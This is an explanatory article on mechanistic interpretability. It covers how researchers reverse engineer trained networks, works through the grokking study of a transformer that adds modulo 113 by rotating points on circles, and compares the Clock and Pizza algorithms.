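# Reverse engineering the algorithms neural networks learn, and how their representations differ from human concepts

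## What reverse engineering a trained network means

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding many numbers. Some of these numbers, called weights, stay the same from one input to the next and determine what the network does. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by making small corrections over many examples. The finished program may translate a letter or play chess even though nobody wrote down a method for either. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the method from the finished network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs, back into source code that people can read.

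### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which, unlike the weights, changes with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. In a network that chooses among several outputs, the last layer gives each output a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

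Two neurons are enough to show why the method can be hard to see from outside. Take two switches, x₁ and x₂, each either off (0) or on (1), and a network whose output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. Write r(z) for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise. Here are two networks that do the job, each with neurons a and b:

- The counting network: a = r(x₁ + x₂), b = r(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = a − 2b.
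- The difference network: a = r(x₁ − x₂), b = r(x₂ − x₁), output = a + b.

| Switches (x₁, x₂) | Counting network (a, b) | Output | Difference network (a, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs on all four inputs but compute them differently. The counting network counts the switches that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. The difference network checks for "first on, second off" and for the reverse, then adds the two results. A learned algorithm is a sequence of steps like these that a network follows across a whole class of inputs, using weights produced by training.

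Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks "aren't built; they're grown." Training usually begins with random weights. It runs the network on an example and measures the error with a formula called the loss. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in those directions and repeats this over a huge number of examples. The loss depends only on the outputs, so the counting network and the difference network would score equally well, and so would a third network that used a method no person would have thought of.

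### The parts of a transformer

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because a late layer can use what a much earlier layer added.

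Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. If xⱼ is the vector at position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, then a head adds W · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ to the vector at position i, where W is a matrix of weights. The shares A determine which positions the head copies from, and W determines what it copies. MLP layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on each position separately. A final set of weights turns the vector into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries.

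A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can do is store how often each token follows each other token. For example, it would give "Obama" a high logit after "Barack". Anything more complex has to come from the layers, and GPT-3 has 96 of them. Elhage and colleagues worked out a good deal of what happens in models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but wrote that they had had much less success with MLP layers.

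### A program that never had source code

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most detailed comparison with software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), he compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

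Engineers can understand an operating system without going through every possible input, because its code is a finite description, vastly shorter than a list of everything the program could ever do. A neural network also accepts far too many inputs for anyone to go through, but its weights are a finite description too, so the number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out understanding it. The explanation is unlikely to be short, and Olah thinks the work will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

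A post on the software blog Made of Bugs points out that one can follow a model's execution step by step and inspect every weight and activation. The difficulty is that the model comes without a human-readable algorithm or names for its variables. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for, and compiled code has usually lost that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly observe that a complete record of one run amounts to a proof that this input gives this output, but explains almost nothing.

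The comparison with reverse engineering a compiled program fails in at least two places. An engineer who recovers a program's source code has found something that once existed, written by a person with particular variables in mind. A trained network never had such source code, and there is no guarantee that a readable version of it exists. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists describe the same animal as organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and don't treat any one of these descriptions as the true one.

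The other failure concerns memory. In ordinary software, most bytes hold one thing each, so it is fairly easy to guess where one variable ends and the next begins. Some neurons also respond to one thing, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers have no settled unit to look for. They use "features" to mean roughly the properties of the input that a network represents, but Olah concedes that the term is surprisingly hard to define well. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words would rule out in advance any feature that people do not understand.

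### One output, or a whole class of problems

People who ask for an explanation of a network may have either of two questions in mind, which are separated in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profits. The first, "Why did the model make this decision?", is about one output, and it led to methods that score each part of an input by its importance. The second, "How does the model solve this class of problems?", is about the algorithm.

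The switches are an example of how different the answers can be. The output is 0 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 because both switches are on. This answer is correct for both networks but doesn't explain how either one works. Answering the question about the whole class requires finding out whether the network counts or takes differences.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activations inside, layer by layer. Describing the difference network as a counter would be behaviorally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because it would get every output right but not the steps that produce them.

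Behavior is still useful evidence. Williams and colleagues argue that carefully chosen behavioral tests, especially on unusual cases and failures, can reveal the signature of a particular algorithm. For example, when both switches are set to 0.5, the counting network outputs 1, while the difference network outputs 0. But choosing such a test requires some idea of the candidate algorithms.

### Decompose, describe, validate

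Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, which they say apply to engines and software as much as to neural networks. The researcher first breaks the system into parts, then forms a hypothesis about what activates each part and what that part changes downstream. The last step is to test the hypothesis and, if it fails, revise either the description of the parts or the division into parts.

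Each step can go wrong. The obvious parts to divide a network into (neurons, attention heads, layers) often have no single function. To describe a part, researchers commonly collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common, which makes it easy to read their own concepts into the pattern. The review's strongest criticism is about testing, where it says researchers in the field have regularly treated hypotheses as conclusions. The tests it recommends include predicting activations on new inputs, explaining the network's unusual mistakes, and replacing a part with a handmade substitute and checking whether the network still works. Researchers can also try a method on a network whose weights were set by hand, where they already know the right answer.

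A researcher can also work in the opposite direction, picking a human concept first and then looking for it in the network. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict the concept from the activations. To look for "both switches on", the researcher would run the network on many inputs, label each one, and train the probe on the pairs of activations and labels. The probe would succeed at once on the counting network, since b is 1 exactly when both switches are on. It could not succeed on the difference network, because the activations there are (0, 0) whether the switches are both on or both off.

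Probes take little compute and are often informative, but they find only what somebody thought to label. A successful probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Suppose the counting network had a third neuron that copied x₁ and had a weight of zero on the output. A probe could recover the state of the first switch perfectly from that neuron, even though the neuron would have no effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore regard probe results as hypotheses that still need a causal test.

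### Two ways to intervene

Ablation is the simpler causal test. The researcher removes a part, often by setting its activation to zero, and sees what changes. In the counting network, setting b to zero changes the output for two switches on from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three cases unchanged. In the difference network, it makes the output wrong only when just the second switch is on. Ablation can therefore distinguish two networks that give the same outputs on all four ordinary inputs.

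Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". A researcher saves the model's activations on the Italian prompt, then runs the model on the French prompt and swaps in a saved activation at one place. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that place carried information about which country the prompt names. The swap cannot locate processing that is the same for both prompts, such as the part of the model that determines that the answer should be a city.

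Both methods can push a network into a state that never arises in normal use, so a strange output may reflect the intervention more than the part being studied.

The three tools correspond quite closely to the conditions in a definition of "representation" that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt from Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, which a probe can check. The network must also use that information, so that performance drops when ablation removes it. Finally, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that if it is patched into a run on an input without the property, the model should behave as if the property were there. The idle third neuron in the counting network meets the first condition but not the other two.

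### What "mechanistic" means

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about networks that classify images. In research on such networks, "interpretability" mostly meant saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels with the most influence on an output. Olah wanted a different name for the study of circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation.

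The meaning has since drifted, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses. The narrow technical sense requires finding causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad technical sense includes any study of its internals. The narrow cultural sense covers all work from one particular community, many of whose members joined out of concern about the risks of advanced AI. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. They attribute the confusion to a historical accident. When the community turned from images to language in 2021, language-processing researchers had already been probing networks and studying single neurons for about five years, and several complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing their tools.

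*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim of reverse engineering as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode (a program in informal notation). Ayonrinde and Jaburi tried to turn this aim into a definition by setting four conditions that an explanation has to meet.

An explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software that picks a token from the probabilities or lets the model use a search engine. It must also be ontic, meaning it refers to things that really exist in the network. An everyday counterexample is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen, which gives a complete chain of causes even though there is no aether.

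The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives every step from cause to effect. "The rod got longer because metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out the mechanism, which is that heat makes the atoms vibrate harder and so increases the average space between them. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, which a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains as yielding testable predictions.

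The third condition is strict. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss a similar proposal, that a mechanistic explanation should cover the whole path from input to output, and note that it would exclude most of the field's early work. One of the best-known results, on induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern such as "ABABA" with "B"), covers only part of that path and leaves out how the model recognizes the pattern. It seems fairer to use the condition to measure how complete an explanation is than to decide whether the work belongs to the field.

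### The argument for starting from the network's own parts

Probing for human concepts is much easier than taking a network apart, so the harder route needs a justification. Sharkey and colleagues offer one, which comes down to four claims:

1. Networks perform some tasks that people do not perform, or cannot.
2. On tasks that both perform, networks often use different methods.
3. A search that is limited to human concepts will therefore miss some of what networks do.
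4. So researchers need to start from the network's own parts and find out what they do.

The first claim is the easiest to support. Some networks predict a protein's folded shape well from its sequence, which nobody can do by looking at the sequence. Language models are a less obvious example because their output looks so much like human writing. But they are trained mainly to predict the next token, which is a different task from writing and one that people are bad at.

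Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured how badly people predict the next token. They had 60 people play a game in which they guessed each token in passages of web text before seeing it. The average accuracy over 18,530 guesses was 29%. GPT-3 scored 56%, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's weights, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, were right between 26% and 32% of the time.

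Language models are also trained to assign good probabilities, which guessing the most likely token does not test. So in a second game, 54 people saw two candidates for the next token and said how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate perplexity, a measure of how much probability a predictor gives to the tokens that actually come next (lower is better). People again did worse than small models. This result is less reliable than the first, because the estimate is worse for anyone who is poor at stating probabilities, some players found the scoring confusing, and the game allowed only eleven levels of confidence. The first result also has a weakness, because tokens are often odd fragments that people don't normally deal with. When the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

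The people in these games lost to models about the size of GPT-2, even though they could write more coherent prose than it could. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the tasks. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over every plausible one and gains from anything that shifts the odds, including details no reader would notice. They conclude that researchers studying such a model should expect it to contain more knowledge of the text than they have themselves.

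None of this establishes the second claim, because a score cannot show whether the method differs. *The Pitfalls of Next-token Prediction* (2024) suggests that some of the models' lead may come from the amount of general knowledge they store, and storing more of the same kinds of fact would not require unfamiliar concepts.

The step to the fourth claim also has problems. Researchers who start from the network's parts still rely on human assumptions, because every technique for dividing up a network depends on some guess about what the parts are like. The parts they find may not make sense, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a network relies on it but people could not understand it even with help. They say the whole enterprise depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, but offer no argument for this.

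To check the second claim, researchers need a task that people already have a familiar method for and a network small enough to take apart. Sharkey and colleagues point to modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, which a small transformer learned to do with a technique that researchers recognized only afterwards.

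## A small transformer that learned addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. It works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is one full turn plus 17 hours, so the answer is 17. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task. They examined its weights and activations and found that it adds by rotating points around a circle.

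### The network and its late jump

The input consists of three tokens, "a b =", where a and b are numbers from 0 to 112. The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. The vector at each position has 128 entries. At the "=" token, the network produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer. Each number is a single token with no digits, so nothing in the input indicates that 18 comes after 17 or that 80 is larger than 50.

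There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping lower the loss. They trained the model for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but it did badly on the test pairs for thousands of epochs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers at OpenAI had already reported such late jumps on similar small tasks and called them grokking. A network that had only stored its training pairs could not have answered the rest, so the weights had to contain some general method.

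### Addition as rotation

Numbers can be placed on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, with 0 at one mark and each following number k marks further round. The whole number k is called the frequency. The number n is then at the angle wₖn from 0, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn. Adding 113 goes exactly k times round the dial, back to the same mark, so 130 and 17 share a position and reducing modulo 113 needs no separate step.

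Nanda and colleagues call the network's algorithm Fourier multiplication. For each of a few frequencies, it works as follows:

1. **Embed.** The vectors that the network looks up for a and b give it cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb), which are the coordinates of the two numbers on the dial. It does not calculate these waves, because training has already written their values into the lookup table.
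2. **Combine.** The attention and MLP layers multiply and add the coordinates to get the position of the sum:
 - cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
 - sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
3. **Score.** For each possible answer c, the final weights compute cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc). For a given c, cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are constants, so this is only a weighted sum of the two values from the previous step.
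4. **Add up.** The logit for c is the sum of these scores over all the frequencies, each multiplied by a constant.

The formulas in step 2 are the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry. (The paper misprints the first one, with a in place of b in the second cosine.) The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer.

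The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For a = 50 and b = 80, the dial with k = 14 has 50 at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. Their coordinates are (0.341, 0.940) and (0.849, −0.528), so the first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786. This is the cosine of 38.2°, which is the sum of the two angles minus a full turn. It is also the angle of 17 on the dial, and 17 is 50 + 80 modulo 113.

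The table shows the scores of four candidate answers if all five frequencies have equal weight.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

One frequency would be enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. On the dial with k = 14, the number 25 sits one mark away from 17, because eight steps of 14 marks come to 112, so it scores 0.998. The right answer has two such neighbors on every dial, so with one frequency the best wrong answer always scores about 0.0015 lower than the right one. Turning such a small gap into a confident prediction would take very large weights, which weight decay discourages.

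But the neighbors differ from dial to dial. With k = 35, the number 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. The right answer's five scores add up to 5, while those of the best wrong answers, 1 and 33, add up to 2.59 each. The real network weights its frequencies unequally, so its logits don't exactly match these totals, but its waves also reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

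The particular frequencies don't matter much. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the network from four other random starting points, it ended up with different sets of three or four. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how training selects the frequencies in a simpler network without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which grow at different rates during training. The frequency that comes to dominate usually started out large, with its waves in the neuron's input and output weights already close to the right alignment.

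### Evidence from the weights and activations

The main tool in this work was the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies. A table of random numbers would contain all 56 frequencies in roughly equal amounts. The network's embedding table contained non-negligible amounts of only six, and the later layers made significant use of only five.

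The same few frequencies appeared throughout the network. For example, as the inputs changed, one attention head's pattern rose and fell with frequency 35, and one neuron's activation with frequency 42. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show what the network does with the waves.

The weights from the neurons to the logits, a table of 113 rows and 512 columns, are better evidence. If the network carries out step 3, the logits should depend on only ten weighted sums of the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues approximated the table using ten such sums, and the norm of the error was less than 0.55% of the table's norm.

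They then checked whether these ten sums contain the position of a + b. The sum that feeds the cosine for k = 14 was approximately 44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b). These are the two products in the angle-addition identity, with nearly equal coefficients and the correct minus sign. A single multiple of cos(w₁₄(a + b)) accounted for 93.2% of the variation in this sum across all inputs. For the other nine sums, the equivalent figure was between 93.5% and 98.2%.

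The individual neurons also fit the account fairly well. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of waves in a and b at a single frequency, and products of those waves, explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The 44 neurons in the group for k = 14 affected the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine at that frequency.

Multiplication is the difficult step, since a neuron mostly adds. In two of the four heads, the share of attention that goes to a is approximately a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The head multiplies this share by a vector that also contains waves, which produces the required products. The other two heads just make the embedded waves larger. The neurons also create products, by replacing negative values with zero. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier write-up of the project,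 gives the example r(0.5 + cos x + cos y) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos x + 0.695 cos y + 0.43 cos x cos y, where r is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and the last term is a product that was not in the input.

Finally, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.73.

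| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the neurons' cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) terms | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
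| Remove the ten weighted sums | 5.27 |

Removing the ten sums made the network worse than uniform guessing, so it depends on them. In most of the other cases the loss went down, which suggests that the discarded parts were slightly harmful leftovers. But a lower loss is not by itself a sign of faithfulness, because any program that adds correctly and confidently would have a low loss, whatever its method.

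The five-cosine formula's fit to the network's own logits, including those for wrong answers, is therefore stronger evidence. With five fitted numbers, the formula accounted for 95% of the variation across all of the roughly 1.4 million logits (113 for each input pair).

Nanda and colleagues varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers, and found a version of the same algorithm in every network that generalized after training with weight decay. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found the angle-addition identities in an image generator that receives pictures of two letters, each standing for a number modulo 23, and draws the letter for their sum. Researchers who changed the architecture in other ways have found different algorithms for the same task.

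Finding such structure depends on how researchers analyze the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies networks that multiply modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one fixed number modulo 113, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. When the researchers used waves in the exponents, they found only a few frequencies. The networks had previously seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method, and the paper attributes this to the wrong choice of waves.

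### What happened before the jump

Test accuracy stays low for thousands of epochs and then rises suddenly, but the network could have started learning the general method before the rise. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for traces of it earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is computed with only the five final frequencies kept in the logits, so it measures how well the general method would do by itself. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those five frequencies deleted. Memorized answers should survive this deletion, because there is no reason for them to be concentrated in five frequencies.

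The two measures divided training into three phases:

- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss stayed high. The network was storing pairs and was not yet using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Training loss and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to rely on the five frequencies even for pairs that it had already memorized.
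- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrank sharply, the remaining memorized component disappeared, and test loss suddenly dropped.

The network had therefore learned the general method well before its test performance jumped. The method did not show in the test results because the memorized component was still adding wrong scores on unseen pairs. The jump came when training removed that component.

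Weight decay seems to drive the change. Without it or some other pressure towards simpler weights, the network never grokked, and excluded loss did not rise. The amount of training data also mattered. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalized straight away, but with 10% or 20% it did not generalize within 40,000 epochs.

Varma, Shah and colleagues developed this into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). A memorizing circuit has to store something for each new training pair, so it needs more total weight as the training set grows. A general circuit needs the same total weight regardless of the size of the training set, but takes longer to learn. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit needs less total weight, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

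The theory predicted two effects that nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked continues training on too small a set of pairs, it should go back to memorizing. A network trained on a set near the critical size should improve late, but only partly. Varma and colleagues observed both effects, and one network trained near the critical size reached 83% test accuracy. These results support the theory better than its fit to the original curves does, because it was designed to explain those curves.

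More recent experiments mostly agree. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared different rules for updating the weights. With several of them, the network fitted the training pairs but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs, apparently because the updates preserved weights that decay would otherwise have removed. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Depending on these settings, the networks memorized, grokked, forgot what they had fitted, or never fitted the training pairs.

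Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, studied the plateau directly. In 20 runs of a small network working modulo 31, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%.

The boundary between the first two phases is less certain. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) took weights from the memorization phase, replaced them with idealized waves, and obtained an accurate adder, even from networks that never learned to generalize. He et al. also describe the memorized solution as a distorted version of the Fourier one, which weight decay then cleans up in two stages. Both papers suggest that the general method begins to form while the network is still memorizing, earlier than the three phases imply. They studied networks without attention, though, so the timing may differ in a transformer.

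Nanda and colleagues could not use their measures to predict when the jump would come. They also chose the five frequencies by looking at the finished network.

### How a person would do it

To add 50 and 80 modulo 113, a person gets 130, sees that this is more than 112, and subtracts 113 to get 17. The network's algorithm includes neither the ordinary sum nor the decision about whether to subtract. On every dial, 130 has the same position as 17, so there is nothing to subtract. The network also scores all 113 possible answers at once, whereas a person arrives at one.

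The network's near misses also differ from a person's. To a person, 18 is very close to 17 and an easy mistake to make, but in the equal-weight example 18 gets one of the lower scores, far below 33.

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers presented the task. People use digits and the order of the numbers, and the network received neither. If someone replaced the 113 numbers with 113 unrelated symbols, the network's task would be the same, but a person would need a key matching symbols to numbers. The task would still have the structure of a cycle of 113 elements, and positions on a circle are a natural way to represent that. The network's solution is also much narrower than the human method, which works with any modulus. The network has no vector for the number 113 and would need new weights for addition modulo 127.

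The case supports the claim that networks and people can use different methods for the same task. It doesn't show that those methods are beyond human understanding, since the trigonometric identities are in school textbooks and the Fourier transform is a standard tool.

The two methods give the same answer for practically every pair, so someone who saw only the network's answers could not have told them apart. The explanation "It answered 17 because 50 + 80 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17" uses correct arithmetic and would convince most people, but this network does not take those steps.

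### What "fully reverse engineer" left out

Nanda and colleagues say in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm", which seems fair for the overall algorithm. They identified what the network represents at each stage, showed how the final weights turn those representations into scores, and tested their explanation by intervening on the network.

The explanation is incomplete. The five-cosine formula does not account for 5% of the variation in the logits, and 79 neurons did not meet the 85% standard. The explanation also omits the path that lets information bypass the MLP layer. Removing that path left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷.

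*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* lists other unresolved details. The embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, which the neurons do not use, and one group of neurons is active on every input for no clear reason. In a later review of the work, Nanda called it a proof of concept and said the problem had been unusually easy, with a small model and a clean task.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection. The original work describes the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 neurons, which set negative values to zero, turn one into the other. The only way to confirm that they do was to run the layer on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, and Yip and colleagues argue that such a check involves no understanding of how the layer works.

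They offer an explanation of this step in a similar network whose attention always divides equally between a and b. Its neurons fall into groups by frequency, and those in a group respond most strongly at different angles, spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as one thin rectangle under a curve, so that adding up the group approximates the area, as in a first calculus course. With s = wₖ(a + b)/2, the area is

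∫ r(cos(s + φ)) cos(wₖc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score from step 3, multiplied by a constant.

When the researchers checked all the inputs, the sum over neurons differed from the exact area by 3% to 5%. They could also prove a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair, but that limit was between 48% and 70%. The proven limit is higher because it leaves out details they could not account for efficiently, such as how errors from neighboring rectangles partly cancel.

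## Different algorithms for the same sum, and how to tell which account is right

The small transformer in the previous section uses attention to help multiply waves together. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what a network does when attention cannot help. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to weight every position equally, so that only the neurons could do the nonlinear work. Both kinds learned to add without errors, and many of the networks placed the numbers on circles. The researchers concluded that the two kinds compute the answer from the circles in different ways, which they named the Clock and the Pizza.

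### Adding 10 and 3 in two ways

Both methods are easier to follow modulo 12, with the numbers on an ordinary clock face. Neighboring hours are 30° apart, and 12 stands for 0.

The Clock, the method from the previous section, adds angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two positions instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is about a quarter of the way from the center to the edge. A line through the center and this midpoint crosses the edge halfway between 12 and 1 and, on the other side, halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoint of every other pair with the answer 1, such as 0 and 1, 2 and 11, or 4 and 9, lies on the same line. Each of the 12 answers has its own line, turned 15° from the next, so the line nearest the midpoint gives the answer. The area closest to each line looks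 like a pair of thin pizza slices.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. Many answers' lines pass through the center, so you can't tell from the midpoint which answer is right. The Clock still works because it adds the angles, and 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8.

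With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are, and their midpoints fall near the center, where the lines are close together. The trained network uses several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong at certain distances between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention still got every answer right.

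The mathematics shows why constant attention favors the Pizza. For a circle of frequency k, let w = 2πk/59. The midpoint is then

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The factor in front gives the distance from the center, and the rest gives the direction, which is at half the angle of a + b. The network has to double that angle and ignore which end of the line the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can compute an absolute value easily, since |z| = r(z) + r(−z), whereas multiplying two inputs is harder for them. The two methods then give a candidate answer c these scores:

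- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On the 12-hour clock, the extra factor is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The Pizza gives the answer 1 in both cases, but with much less confidence for 10 + 3.

### Telling the two apart

Since the Pizza uses only the sum of the two embedded vectors, a small change to a's vector has the same effect on each logit as the same change to b's vector. In the Clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues measured these effects by computing each logit's gradients, which give the change in the logit per small change in each entry of a vector. They then compared the direction of the gradient for a's vector with that for b's. The average similarity was 99.37% in a network with constant attention and 33.36% in one with ordinary attention.

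The formulas also differ in whether the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. A metric called distance irrelevance measures this dependence. It is the standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same distance, averaged over all distances and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. It is close to 0 if distance explains nearly all the variation, and close to 1 if distance hardly matters. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

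Finally, they isolated each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network and tried to predict all of its logits, including those for wrong answers. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. A formula for the wrong algorithm can evidently fit quite well, so a good fit is stronger evidence when researchers have also tested a competing formula.

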